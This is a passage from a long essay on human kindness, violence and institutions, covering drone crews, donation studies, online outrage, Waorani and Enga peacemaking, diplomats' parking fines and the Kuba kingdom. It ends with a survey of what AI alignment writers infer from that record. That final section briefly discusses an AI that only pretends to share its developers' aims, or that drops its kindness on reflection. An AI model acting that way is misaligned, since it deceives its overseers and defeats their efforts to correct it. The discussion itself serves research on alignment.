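Drone crews may work thousands of kilometres from their targets, yet see them more clearly than most artillery crews or bomber pilots have seen theirs. *The War You Never Leave* (2025) says American crews must keep watching after a strike, while people on the ground carry away bleeding survivors and wrap the dead in blankets. Sanderlin, in *Psychiatric Issues in Drone Operators*, reports that 88 per cent of crew members had seen targets die on live video, and 54 per cent had seen civilians die.

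If physical distance removed sympathy, drone operators should feel little for the people they attack. Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms*, surveyed 1,084 US Air Force drone operators. About 4.3 per cent met the symptom criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), compared with 10 to 18 per cent of troops returning from deployment. However, the operators' rate may be no higher than that of American adults in general, because about 3.5 per cent of them have PTSD in any given year, which is within the survey's margin of error. Only half of the operators contacted responded, and those who worked more than 50 hours a week were more likely to have symptoms, so exhaustion may explain some of the symptoms.

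A better test is whether distress depends on what the crews have seen and done. In *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria*, Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2019) studied 715 operators who had witnessed at least one traumatic event on screen. About 6 per cent met the symptom criteria for PTSD, and the risk was higher for those who had seen more bystanders killed or who felt partly responsible for a bystander's death. In *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*, Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026) measured moral injury in about 370 drone personnel. Moral injury is the distress that follows doing or witnessing something one believes to be wrong, and it was most strongly linked to events involving noncombatants and to a sense of responsibility.

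Not every study finds serious distress. Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016), in *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, tested 41 Israeli operators, most of whom had watched battlefield scenes. Their average depression and anxiety scores were well below the level for a diagnosis. A few operators could still have been badly affected, but the sample was too small to measure how many. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, conclude that crews who carry out strikes report more guilt than crews who only watch, although the two groups may not differ in their rates of diagnosed PTSD.

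The link to bystander deaths suggests that video can arouse sympathy or guilt at any distance, but those feelings usually came after the strike. None of these surveys measured how often crews refused to fire, so they are evidence that the disposition still operates when people see victims on a screen, but not that it stops anyone from firing.

### One victim and many

Statistics about large numbers of people leave out individual names and faces. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid American participants $5 to complete a survey, then let them donate some of the money to Save the Children. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43, so the statistics seemed to weaken the appeal of Rokia's story.

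Later research has found a much smaller effect or none. Lee and Feeley (2016) combined 41 comparisons and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. With an effect that size, if one randomly chosen person read about a single victim and another read statistics, the first would give more about 53 per cent of the time, ignoring ties. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated parts of the Rokia study with 1,004 people and detected no effect, but the donations were hypothetical.

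The effect has also failed to appear in real donations. Lesner and Rasmussen (2014) sent fundraising letters to 25,797 previous donors to a Danish charity, and letters about one identified victim did not raise significantly more than letters about statistical victims. People who have already given to a charity may need less persuading than a student with $5 in hand. Even so, the original result looks like an overestimate, and a name and a photograph do not dependably increase giving.

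The evidence that people neglect scale is stronger. In a survey by Desvousges and colleagues (1993), separate groups said how much they would pay to prevent 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. One way to express this insensitivity is

payment = k × Nᵃ

where N is the number of birds and k is a constant. If every bird counted equally, a would be 1, and a hundred times as many birds would be worth a hundred times as much. The first and last answers imply that a is about 0.02, so ten times as many birds would raise the payment by only about 5 per cent.

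Ignoring numbers is not always a mistake. If a $5 donation feeds one child for a week, it does so whether a thousand or a million others are hungry, so a larger famine is not by itself a reason to expect more from each gift. This defence applies to the statistics shown alongside Rokia's story but not to the bird study, because its respondents were supposedly paying to save every bird. They may instead have named a sum that expressed general support for wildlife.

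Kogut and Ritov (2005) asked some people to help one sick child and others to help a group of eight, and the single child attracted more help. When people had to choose between the child and the group, more of them chose the group. A disposition that evolved in small camps may produce a similar feeling for one child and for eight, but people can still take numbers into account when they see both options together.

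### Hostility online

People who argue online often cannot see one another. Lapidot-Lefler and Barak (2012) had 142 participants debate a dilemma in pairs by text chat, and varied whether they knew each other's personal details, could see each other and had to keep eye contact through a camera. Lack of eye contact contributed more to hostile language than anonymity did. This result fits the idea that seeing a listener's face restrains people, as speakers in a small camp would have seen their listeners' reactions.

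Concealing names has less consistent effects. Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016) analysed 532,197 comments on a German petition website and found that commenters who used their real names were more aggressive than those who did not. Rost and colleagues argue that the commenters saw themselves as defending social norms against wrongdoers, which would give them a reason to want credit. Because commenters chose whether to be anonymous, the comparison does not show what would happen if a website required real names.

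Bor and Petersen (2022) tested the mismatch explanation most directly, in eight studies with 8,434 people in all, including surveys in the United States and Denmark. People who were hostile in political discussions online were generally hostile offline too, and they tended to be strongly motivated by status. This counts against the idea that the internet makes ordinary people hostile, since many people who were polite face to face would then have been aggressive online. Much of the evidence on offline behaviour was self-reported, but it is hard to see why people would admit to aggression in one setting and conceal it in the other.

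Online hostility may seem more common because a post can reach thousands of people, whereas an insult at dinner reaches only a few. Lee and colleagues (2025) found that Americans believed 43 per cent of Reddit users had posted severely toxic comments, when the true figure was about 3 per cent. Avalle and colleagues (2024) examined some 500 million comments on eight platforms over 34 years and found no general increase in the toxicity of conversations.

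### How an audience rewards outrage

Even if the internet does not make people hostile, it may reinforce the hostility they already have. Moral outrage is anger at wrongdoing and a wish to blame or punish the wrongdoer. Like punishment in economic games, it can help to enforce norms. A forager who confronted a bully risked a fight, but someone who denounces a stranger online usually risks little and can receive hundreds of likes for it.

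Brady and colleagues (2021) tested whether this approval changes behaviour. They used software to identify outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. When a user's outraged tweets received twice as much feedback as usual, the user expressed about 2 to 3 per cent more outrage the next day. Outside events could have produced some of this link, so the researchers also ran experiments with 240 people on a simulated platform. Participants who earned more likes for outrage learned to choose outraged posts more often.

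The effect of feedback on any one person is therefore small, although it could accumulate over years or matter more for users with large audiences. Platforms also choose which posts people see. Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the posts Twitter's engagement-based algorithm showed users with the same users' chronological feeds. Sixty-two per cent of the political tweets the algorithm selected expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent of those in the chronological feed.

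For ten days during the 2024 American election campaign, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) showed 1,256 X users either more or fewer posts that expressed hostility to political opponents. This shifted the users' feelings towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Guess and colleagues (2023) gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months in 2020 and found no significant change in political polarisation. The results may differ because a chronological feed changes everything a person sees, while Piccardi's team targeted hostile posts.

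### Help at a distance

Technology can also supply the missing cues. In September 2015, newspapers and social media spread a photograph of Alan Kurdi, a two-year-old Syrian boy who had drowned on the way to Greece. Slovic and colleagues (2017) found that average daily donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees rose from about $3,850 in the week before the photograph appeared to $214,300 in the week after. The war had already killed hundreds of thousands of people without prompting a comparable response.

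Donations fell most of the way back to their earlier level within about six weeks. But the number of new monthly donors also rose tenfold that month, so a brief feeling led some people to make a lasting commitment. The photograph may not have caused the whole increase, because refugees were arriving in Sweden in large numbers at the time and there was no comparable group of Swedes who hadn't seen it.

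Adena and Hager (2025) randomly assigned almost 8,000 German postcode areas either to be shown Save the Children fundraising videos on Facebook or to a control group that was shown none. The videos increased the number of donations and the amount raised, during the campaign and for five weeks afterwards, and brought in more than they cost. But some of the money came at the expense of similar charities. The different videos worked about equally well, which is further reason to doubt that success depends on one particular way of presenting a victim.

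An audience can reward generosity as well as outrage. In the Ice Bucket Challenge of 2014, people filmed themselves being drenched in cold water and publicly challenged their friends to do the same or donate to research on ALS, a fatal nerve disease. The American ALS Association received $100.9 million in a month, compared with $2.8 million in the same period a year earlier. A revival the following summer raised a small fraction of that.

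Crowdfunding websites let people ask for help directly, but some appeals get far more attention than others. Kenworthy and Igra (2022) studied 437,596 American medical appeals on GoFundMe between 2016 and 2020. The appeals raised more than $2 billion from 21.7 million donations, an average of roughly $90 per donation. Only 12 per cent of the appeals reached their target, and 16 per cent received nothing. Many donors are friends or relatives of the patient, so the total does not measure generosity to strangers.

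Jack and Suri (2014) studied M-Pesa, a Kenyan service for sending money by mobile phone. After a setback such as illness or a lost job, spending fell by about 7 per cent in households that did not use the service. It did not detectably fall in households that did, partly because relatives and friends elsewhere sent them money. The old willingness to help kin had not weakened with distance, and cheap transfers made it more useful.

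Distant strangers still receive only a small part of what people give. Giving USA (2025) estimated that Americans donated $592.5 billion to charity in 2024, of which about 6 per cent went to international affairs. Parochialism may explain some of this, but donors also know more about local charities and can more easily check what their money achieves.

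## Cases in which institutions or culture changed and genes did not

Genetic change cannot explain why the same people start to treat others differently within a few years. It is also unlikely to explain why two peoples who shared ancestors a few centuries ago behave differently. Such cases are the best evidence that institutions and customs affect how people treat one another, but the cause is often hard to identify because several conditions usually changed at once.

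### How the Waorani stopped feuding

The Waorani farm and hunt in the forests of eastern Ecuador. At their first peaceful contact with outsiders, in 1958, they numbered about 600 and had one of the highest homicide rates ever recorded. Robarchek and Robarchek, in *Cultures of War and Peace*, cite family histories in which more than 60 per cent of adult deaths over five generations were violent. Feuds among the Waorani caused 44 per cent of adult deaths, and raids between Waorani and outsiders caused 17 per cent. By comparison, Thomson and Halstead's estimate of lethal violence among foragers before farming is equivalent to about 3.4 per cent of all deaths.

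Among the Waorani, a feud could start with a snakebite if the victim's father blamed a sorcerer. *Rage, Revenge, and Religion*, by Boster, Yost and Peeke, explains why these feuds were so hard to end. A man known for his rage may deter a first attack, because his enemies expect him to retaliate whatever the risk. But after an attack, both sides have dead relatives to avenge, and the same rage keeps the killing going. The Waorani had tried to make peace by giving presents and exchanging spouses, but the truces broke down because an enemy who had lost a brother could not convince anyone that he had given up revenge.

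The missionaries who arrived in 1958 had no police or soldiers to support them. Waorani men had killed Rachel Saint's brother and Elisabeth Elliot's husband two years earlier, but the two women came to live among the killers and did not seek revenge. Later, aircraft dropped tools and food to hostile bands, and Waorani who had made peace spoke to their relatives through loudspeakers. Between 1967 and 1973, more than 500 people moved to a single mission settlement, where former enemies fed and nursed them.

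Boster and colleagues argue that conversion to Christianity made a promise of peace believable because keeping the promise put the convert at risk. Geketa, a feared leader of raids, told his relatives not to avenge him if he was killed, giving up some of his protection. When young men later killed his sister, he did not retaliate. Men like Geketa led the raids and then stopped, so the change cannot have been genetic. *Life histories, blood revenge, and reproductive success among the Waorani of Ecuador* found, from the raiding histories of 95 warriors, that more aggressive men had lower reproductive success. Selection may therefore have been working against the most aggressive men, but far too slowly to end the raids in about fifteen years.

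The main alternative explanation is that the Waorani wanted what peace would bring, including steel tools, medicine and marriage partners. Bands gave up raiding within months of contact, so Robarchek and Robarchek think these benefits only reinforced a decision people had already made. But aircraft had dropped gifts for months before anyone met on the ground, so the bands already knew some of the benefits. They also had an unusually strong reason to stop raiding. In Penn State's *Warriors do not always get girl*, the anthropologist Stephen Beckerman describes them as well on the way to killing themselves off.

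Christian belief cannot have been essential, since some bands that did not consider themselves Christian also stopped raiding. They may have needed only an assurance that their enemies would stop too. Much of the evidence comes from what people remembered after adopting the new values, and Peeke belonged to the organisation whose linguists had translated the New Testament for the Waorani. Occasional killings continued after the peace, and in 2003 a group of Waorani men carried out a revenge raid on the Taromenane, an isolated people living nearby.

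Robarchek and Robarchek also compare the Waorani with the Semai of Malaysia, who farm and hunt in a similar forest with similar tools but almost never kill anyone. Scarcity doesn't explain the difference, because the Waorani had better soil and more game. But the two peoples' ancestors separated tens of thousands of years ago, so this comparison is weaker evidence against a genetic explanation than the change within the Waorani is.

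### Guns and village courts among the Enga

From about 1850, long before they had a state, Enga clans in highland Papua New Guinea made peace by paying compensation in pigs to the enemies they had fought, which allowed trade to resume. Australian officials imposed peace in the 1950s, but *The End of War in Papua New Guinea* (2014) describes a sudden return of tribal warfare in the mid-to-late 1970s, around the time of independence.

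These wars caused few deaths while men fought with bows. In 1990, young men adopted shotguns and semi-automatic rifles against the wishes of most of their elders, and clans began to hire gunmen known as "Rambos". *Toward peace*, by Wiessner and Pupu, examines 501 wars from the following two decades and 129 customary court sessions. The averages in the table come from the University of Utah's *How Tribal Courts Can End War* (2012).

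| Period | Average deaths per war |
|---|---|
| Before colonial rule | 3.7 |
| 1991–1995 | 19 |
| 1996–2000 | 17 |
| 2001–2005 | 10 |
| 2006–2010 | 5 |

The wars killed 4,816 people over twenty years in a population of 400,000 to 500,000, or about 54 per 100,000 people a year. This is roughly half of Thomson and Halstead's estimate for foragers before farming. The fivefold rise in deaths per war shows how much weapons can change the death toll when the fighters are much the same.

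Deaths then fell, although the guns remained. Elders and church leaders revived village courts, where local magistrates use custom to settle disputes, usually by arranging compensation in pigs. They also sent a quarter of the fighters home to drink Coca-Cola and make peace, which updated a custom of chewing sugar cane. The share of wars that ended with five or fewer deaths rose from 23 per cent in 1991–1995 to 74 per cent in 2006–2010.

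Only 10 per cent of cases in the state's district courts ended in a fine or a prison sentence, while 98 per cent of cases in the customary courts that handled disputes between tribes ended in compensation or an agreement to negotiate. The comparison is not quite fair, because many district court cases failed when the parties took them to the customary courts. But people evidently preferred a court that let both clans keep their reputations and go on trading.

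The courts cannot be the whole explanation, because the state set them up in 1974 and they failed to contain the fighting of the 1990s. Polly Wiessner, the anthropologist who led the study, thinks the Enga returned to the courts after war had exhausted them economically, and that Christianity then gave them a shared language of peace. The number of wars kept rising until about 2009, so average deaths per war may have fallen partly because there were more small wars. But few wars of any size took place in 2010 and 2011.

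Wiessner and Pupu warned that the peace might not last because, as Enga society grew, people might refuse to pay compensation for clan members they barely knew. Serious fighting returned in November 2021, according to UCDP's *Ambulin, Lungupin, Nenei, Sau, Sau Walep, Yandamau, Yopo*, named after one of the alliances involved. An ambush in February 2024 killed an estimated 60 to 70 people, and hired gunmen caused most of the deaths. The two sides signed a peace accord that July, but Devpolicy's *Slow peacebuilding to prevent the outbreak of fighting following peace* (2025) reports that fighting broke out again in August 2025. UCDP's *Yakuman* describes a separate conflict that had killed 31 people by that November.

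ReliefWeb's *Enga Province, Papua New Guinea* (2026) describes the fighting as sustained and professional, with systematic attacks on civilians. Devpolicy notes that businessmen and politicians in distant cities help pay for it. Village courts depend on magistrates who know both sides and on clans that answer for their members, so they have much less influence over a hired gunman or a sponsor who lives elsewhere. In RNZ's *Leaders of PNG province plagued by violence*, Enga's governor, Peter Ipatas, says that tribes used to discuss whether to fight but that armed men now respect no authority.

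### Diplomats' parking fines

Until November 2002, diplomats at the United Nations could ignore New York's parking fines because they had immunity from prosecution. In five years they accumulated more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, worth over $18 million. Diplomats from different countries did similar work on the same few streets, which makes their behavior relatively easy to compare.

*Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) compared unpaid tickets from 149 countries with a survey-based corruption index. The table gives some of the results, with higher scores meaning more corruption.

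| Country | Corruption score | Unpaid tickets per diplomat a year, before enforcement | After enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | −1.07 | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 0.25 | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Nigeria | 1.01 | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | −1.00 | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Ecuador | 0.74 | 0 | 0 |
| Norway | −2.35 | 0 | 0 |

Diplomats from more corrupt countries tended to leave more parking tickets unpaid. Fisman and Miguel's model predicts about 80 per cent fewer unpaid tickets for a country with Norway's corruption score than for one with Nigeria's. The link remained when the researchers allowed for national income and region, and when they counted only tickets issued at night and away from the UN. But some countries, such as Kuwait and Ecuador, did not fit the pattern well.

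In late 2002, the city began removing the diplomatic plates of cars with several unpaid tickets. Diplomats from the average country had left about 196 tickets a year unpaid before the change and fewer than 4 a year after it, though nothing about their upbringing had changed. This roughly fiftyfold fall was ten times the fivefold difference in unpaid tickets that culture made between Nigeria's score and Norway's. The size of the fall depends on the penalty, since losing the use of a car is a serious inconvenience.

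Fisman and Miguel attribute the behaviour before 2002 to norms alone. But some foreign ministries may have disciplined staff who embarrassed them, in which case enforcement at home would explain part of Norway's record. The diplomats' behaviour over time suggests that norms mattered but weakened without enforcement. Violations became more frequent the longer diplomats stayed in New York, and the proportional increase was fastest among those from less corrupt countries. They seem to have learned that they could break the rule safely, and they did not adopt the habits of New Yorkers, who had to pay their fines.

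### The heirs of the Kuba kingdom

Norbert Elias theorized that people who live under an effective state gradually internalize its rules. The Kuba kingdom, in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo, is a rare test of this theory. An outsider named Shyaam founded the kingdom in the 1620s by uniting villages and small chiefdoms, and it developed taxes, a police force and courts with juries. The Lele lived across the Kasai river, which formed the kingdom's western boundary. They had migrated to the region with the ancestors of the central Kuba but never had such a state.

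Lowes, Nunn and colleagues (2017), in *The Evolution of Culture and Institutions*, tested 499 people in the city of Kananga, 80 of them Kuba. In one game, players who followed the rules would on average have allocated 1,500 of 3,000 Congolese francs to someone else, and nobody could tell whether a particular player had cheated. The average allocation was 1,002 francs. People in every large group cheated, but the Kuba allocated 112 francs less than the others. Compared with the Lele alone, the central Kuba allocated 141 francs less, or 165 less after adjusting for age, sex and the year of the test.

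In a version of the ultimatum game, players divided real banknotes alone in a tent and could pocket some of them. Eight of the 80 Kuba players (10 per cent) did so, compared with 16 of the 419 others (3.8 per cent), so a few individuals account for much of the difference.

Lowes and colleagues explain the results with a model by the economist Guido Tabellini. Parents who want their children to behave honestly can put effort into teaching them to dislike cheating. If courts and police will make the children behave anyway, parents gain less from this teaching and do less of it. After several generations, the state's subjects behave well but have weaker consciences. Consistent with this model, Kuba parents placed less importance than other parents on teaching obedience and rule-following, but the two groups did not differ significantly on teaching imagination.

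The researchers found no evidence that migration, farmland, income or distrust of foreign researchers explained the difference. Central Kuba players did get slightly more questions about the rules of the ultimatum game wrong than Lele players. A deeper problem is that the study compares only one kingdom with one set of neighbours across one river. Anything else that happened to either people in the past four centuries could have affected their honesty, and a larger sample from the same two peoples would not solve this. Lowes and colleagues accept that other states may have had different effects.

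Genetic change is an unlikely explanation, because the kingdom was founded only about fifteen generations ago by people who shared recent ancestors with the Lele. The kingdom seems to have weakened people's respect for rules but not their kindness, since the Kuba gave about as much as everyone else in dictator games.

### Cousin marriage and trust in strangers

By the eleventh century, the Western Church forbade marriage even between sixth cousins. It also banned polygamy and marriage to many in-laws. Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues proposed in 2019 that these rules broke up clans, so that Europeans had to find partners, allies and business associates outside the family and came to trust strangers more.

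"The Church, Intensive Kinship, and Global Psychological Variation" (2019) compares countries and European regions by how many centuries they had spent under the Western Church before 1500. Longer exposure went with weaker kinship ties, more individualism, and greater trust and fairness towards strangers. Within Italy, people gave less blood and relied more on cash in provinces where cousin marriage had been more common in the twentieth century. Diplomats from countries with tight kinship networks also left more parking tickets unpaid in New York. To separate family background from current institutions, the paper compares children of immigrants who had grown up in the same European countries, and again finds differences related to their parents' origins.

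In another 2019 study, Benjamin Enke used ethnographic records of extended families, clans and rules about where couples live after marriage. He found that people whose ancestors had tight kinship systems were more loyal to their own group but trusted outsiders less and were more willing to cheat them. People from societies with looser kinship relied more on moral rules that apply to everyone. In his account, people cooperate in both kinds of society but differ in whom they cooperate with.

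Neighbouring societies are not statistically independent cases, which is a problem for these studies. France and Belgium share much of their history, so counting them as separate confirmations exaggerates the evidence. In 2023, Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson reanalysed twelve published cross-country correlations. After they allowed for geographical and cultural closeness, half were compatible with no relationship. Comparisons within countries reduce this problem but do not remove it, since neighbouring provinces also share histories.

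Another objection is that cousin marriage may have been too rare for the Church's ban on it to have transformed European families. Shaw and Saller argued in 1984 that it had been rare among Roman aristocrats in the western empire, and Ringbauer, Novembre and Steinrücken (2021) found few signs of first-cousin marriage in the DNA of most ancient populations. Schulz and colleagues can reply that the bans covered far more distant relatives and were part of a wider attack on clans. It is uncertain how strictly people obeyed the bans, especially as the rich could often buy exemptions.

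American states are a better test of cause and effect because they banned marriage between first cousins at different times. Ghosh, Hwang and Squires (2023) used marriages between people with the same surname to identify families in which cousins had often married. After a ban, members of these families were more likely to leave farms for cities, and they gradually moved into better-paid work. More of them also ended up in institutions for the old, sick or poor, which suggests that relatives were supporting one another less. This is evidence that a marriage law can weaken help within families over a few generations, though the study did not measure kindness to strangers.

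### Disasters and police strikes

When enforcement failed after the Kobe earthquake of 1995, people mostly helped one another, which suggests that more than enforcement restrains people from harming each other. By one widely cited estimate, about 35,000 people needed rescuing from collapsed buildings, and relatives and neighbours freed about 27,000 of them. More than a million volunteers came to help over the following months. Disaster researchers have found similar cooperation after many earthquakes and floods.

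The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli, who had long argued that looting was rare after natural disasters, documented widespread looting on the Caribbean island of St Croix after a hurricane in 1989. He linked it to existing inequality and crime, ineffective police, and the scale of the destruction.

Two power cuts in New York show how much circumstances matter. There was very little looting when the city lost power for a night in November 1965, but looters and vandals damaged 1,616 shops when it lost power again in July 1977. The 1977 failure came after dark in a heatwave, when unemployment was high and most shopkeepers had gone home. The 1965 failure began at about half past five, when many shopkeepers were still in their shops.

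Police strikes isolate the effect of law enforcement better, since they leave homes and food supplies intact. When Montreal's police stopped work for 16 hours in October 1969, robbers raided six banks, crowds looted about a hundred shops, and two people died. But Erdwin Pfuhl examined strikes in eleven American cities in the 1970s and found no significant or systematic rise in reported crime. Senior officers often kept patrolling during these strikes, and victims may have reported fewer crimes with few officers on duty, so the study could have missed an increase.

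Copenhagen went without regular police for much longer. German occupiers arrested the city's force in September 1944. The criminologist Johannes Andenaes reports that robberies rose from about ten a month to more than a hundred. Fraud and embezzlement did not increase noticeably. Victims of these crimes usually know who cheated them, so offenders still risked their reputations.

A small number of people can cause a tenfold rise in robbery. If a different person had committed each of a hundred robberies a month for seven months, only one in a thousand of the city's roughly 700,000 people would have taken part. Most people therefore seem to behave decently for months without much risk of arrest, while a small minority does a great deal of harm. It is less certain that the majority would stay decent for a generation, because everyone in Copenhagen had learned their habits under a working police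 force, and the diplomats' good habits wore off slowly.

### Survivors of war

Many survivors of war become more cooperative. Bauer, Blattman and colleagues reviewed nearly twenty studies in 2016, with surveys and experiments from more than 40 countries. People who had experienced more violence were on average more likely to join local groups, take part in community life and behave generously in experimental games. In Sierra Leone, for example, Bellows and Miguel found that people whose households had suffered more in the civil war attended more community meetings.

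Cooperative people may have been more likely to survive or to stay in their villages, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody had changed. Attackers may also have targeted people who were already active in their communities. Several of the studies address this by comparing neighbours in places where the violence was fairly indiscriminate. These comparisons make it less likely that selection explains the whole pattern, but researchers cannot randomly assign exposure to war.

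The cooperation often extends only to members of the same group. Bauer, Cassar and colleagues (2014) tested people in Georgia and Sierra Leone with different levels of exposure to war. Those who had experienced it between the ages of about 7 and 20 shared more equally with members of their own group, but not with outsiders. This fits the idea that conflict triggers an evolved tendency to rely on one's own group, and the age range overlaps with the years when children learn local norms.

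Whom people count as their own side depends on the war. In Tajikistan, where neighbours had fought one another in the civil war of the 1990s, Cassar, Grosjean and Whitt (2013) found that people exposed to more violence trusted members of their local community less. Living in the same village had not protected them, and they relied more on kin.

### Whether institutions replaced the old dispositions or redirected them

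Most of these institutions worked with feelings that people already had. Enga magistrates let a murdered member's clan defend its honour by winning pigs instead of killing someone. Waorani converts came to regard former enemies as members of the same community. The feuds had also drawn on attachment to relatives, since men killed others in rage at the death of their kin. Care for one's own family can therefore lead to murder or to a settlement, depending on what others expect and can guarantee.

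In Works in Progress, Thomson and Halstead argue that the speed with which violent societies have accepted peace suggests that non-violent norms appeal to people everywhere. They believe that humans evolved both an aversion to violence and a taste for revenge. The Waorani's relief when the killing stopped fits this view, but fear of being killed would also make people welcome peace. The evidence for an aversion to harming others would be clearer if the Waorani had also stopped attacking people who could not strike back, but the Taromenane raid suggests they had not.

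Compliance with parking rules is harder to explain as a redirected disposition. Leaving a car in a loading bay harms no visible victim and rarely damages the driver's standing at home, so New York could not appeal to much feeling against it. The city relied on penalties, and most of the violations ended at once. The Kuba results suggest a risk in relying on penalties, because parents who depend on the courts may stop teaching their children to follow rules when nobody is watching.

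When order broke down, people in Enga fought as tribes and alliances, and people in Tajikistan turned to their relatives. This suggests that institutions had not replaced the old loyalties. If they had, people should have acted as isolated individuals. Hired gunmen are an exception because they kill for clans that are not their own, but the clans that pay them are still fighting over land and revenge.

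## What writers on AI alignment have inferred from this record

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. A system can behave well in every situation its developers test, then behave badly once it becomes far more capable and meets new situations. Humans went through a similar change, because natural selection shaped their motives in forager bands and they later acquired armies, courts and the internet. Some alignment researchers therefore treat human kindness as a test case for whether good behavior lasts through such a change.

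### The hopeful reading

*The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment*, a 2022 post, responds to a familiar cautionary story about evolution. Evolution "trained" people to spread their genes by making sex pleasant, the story goes, but people invented contraception and kept the pleasure without the children. The post points out that many people still want children enough to pay for fertility treatment, and that people also adopt, buy malaria nets for strangers on other continents and protect tigers. It adds that most would refuse a life of perfect bliss if everyone else had to die for it. The author is unsure why, but suggests that human rewards may have an upper limit, so that sixteen children feel no better than three.

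Falling birth rates are evidence against the idea that people kept evolution's "goal" of reproduction. So is the fact, raised in a reply to the post, that nearly all men pass up sperm donation, which could give them hundreds of offspring. Neither fact is evidence about kindness. The post's author attributes most of the harm people do to one another to failures of coordination rather than bad motives. That explanation fits the Waorani feuds, where truces failed because neither side could trust the other, but not the Nazi murder of six million Jews, which no mutual guarantee would have prevented.

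In 2022, the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued that since some people certainly care about others, some process in the brain and in upbringing produces that care, and researchers can study it. In the discussion under *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment*, Pope argued that evolution built a learning process rather than installing values directly. This process forms each person's values from experience and fairly consistently produces kindness. Engineers may be able to copy it without repeating the evolution that produced it, much as the Wright brothers learned from birds.

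The child studies support part of this. Toddlers in very different societies start to help at about the same age, so human learning seems to produce that behaviour reliably. Generosity that requires a sacrifice depends much more on local norms, so anyone who copied the learning process would also have to choose the upbringing.

Another participant in the discussion preferred an explanation by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, in which cooperators tend to live near other cooperators and people copy whoever does well. People on the border between a cooperative and an uncooperative group see that the cooperators are better off and join them. The participant doubted that this would restrain a powerful AI, which would not have grown up among humans and would have little reason to expect them to act as it does.

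A later forum debate produced a bolder claim, that an anthropologist 100,000 years ago who understood innate human drives could have predicted modern values such as empathy for one's own group, parental love and revenge. All three predictions would have come true, but they leave out how strong each value would be and whom it would cover. "One's own group" has meant both a small band and a nation of millions. The anthropologist would hardly have foreseen that Parisian mothers would send nearly all their babies to wet-nurses, or that killings between unrelated English people would become so rare. The prediction also fits the Waorani equally well before and after they stopped killing one another.

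A critic in the same debate added that these values lasted because they helped people keep allies and influence. If so, the successful prediction is weak evidence about an agent that no longer needs allies.

### The sceptical reading

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, stresses how much has changed. In 2025 he imagined a designer called Ev, short for evolution, who left humans as they were 100,000 years ago and now finds them doing and wanting things that Ev would never have expected. A reader replied that much has stayed the same, because people still work hard to avoid pain and injury even though the dangers now include cars. Both are right, since parents still want their children to do well, but some now want specific things for them that no forager wanted, such as a place at a particular university.

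Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2022 that training is unlikely to give an AI anything like human kindness. Kindness helped human ancestors form alliances, but a record of honesty could have served the same purpose. The details of human kindness, such as how long patience lasts and which kinds of cheating people notice, also seem accidental. The Kuba kingdom offers some support for the idea that other things can substitute for prosocial instincts in humans. Where courts and police made people behave, parents seem to have put less effort into teaching children to value following rules for its own sake.

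Soares also worried that an AI examining its own motives might notice that it is kind only to people it can see, and resolve the inconsistency by dropping the kindness instead of extending it. People face the same inconsistency, and reflection sometimes extends their concern. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) randomly assigned university students to a class on the ethics of eating meat or on another subject. Meat then fell from 52 to 45 per cent of larger campus food purchases among students in the meat ethics class, and stayed at 52 per cent in the other group. The effect was small, and an AI might lack the human feelings that the students could consult when they reflected.

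In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss why people wince when they see someone drop a rock on a toe. They guess that human ancestors predicted one another by using their own brains as a model, and so came to feel some of the pain they imagined. This guess fits de Waal's view that empathy begins with sharing another's emotional state. An AI starts without toes or a humanlike brain, so it would have to learn to predict people in some other way and need not wince. But some people with psychopathic traits work out what others feel without being moved by it, so even a humanlike brain does not guarantee sympathy.

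Yudkowsky and Soares say human values also depended on the course of history. They think Christian universalism, the belief that God made all people and gave them equal standing, clearly helped to end slavery. They think hardly any society has yet shown it can sustain universal concern for a century or two without a universalist religion.

Christian belief alone cannot have produced the mass movement against slavery, because Christians had owned slaves for well over a thousand years before it began. Mohist philosophers in ancient China also argued that people should care impartially for everyone, so the idea of universal concern was not uniquely Christian. In Britain, Christianity may have added an organised public that acted on the idea. The experimental evidence that religion makes people more generous or honest is weak. In Henrich's games, the link between world religions and generosity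 disappeared after the researchers allowed for differences between continents. Norway ranked near the top for returning lost wallets, although few Norwegians attend church regularly. But Norway has been this secular for only a few generations, so its example cannot yet show what happens after a century or two.

Even if human kindness was an accident, an AI without it would not necessarily be dangerous. Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* that an AI's motives can be quite unlike human ones, as long as they lead it to behave safely whenever it has a real chance to do serious harm. He concedes that this leaves the worry that an AI may only pretend to share its developers' aims. As a small-scale human example, New York used law enforcement to get diplomats to park legally without making them care about keeping loading bays clear.

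### Whether "generalised correctly" is circular

Optimists say that human values generalised correctly from the ancestral environment to the modern one. Critics ask what "correctly" means. If researchers use the same behaviour to infer which values people were supposed to acquire and to check whether they acquired them, the intended and acquired values must match, even in a much crueller species. The table shows how this reasoning can fit almost any observation.

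| Trait | Example | How an optimist can count it |
|---|---|---|
| Common and good | Empathy | A success |
| Rare and bad | Psychopathy | A success, because most people lack it |
| Rare and good | Boundless compassion | No failure, because it was never part of normal values |
| Common and bad | Selfishness | No failure, because it is normal |

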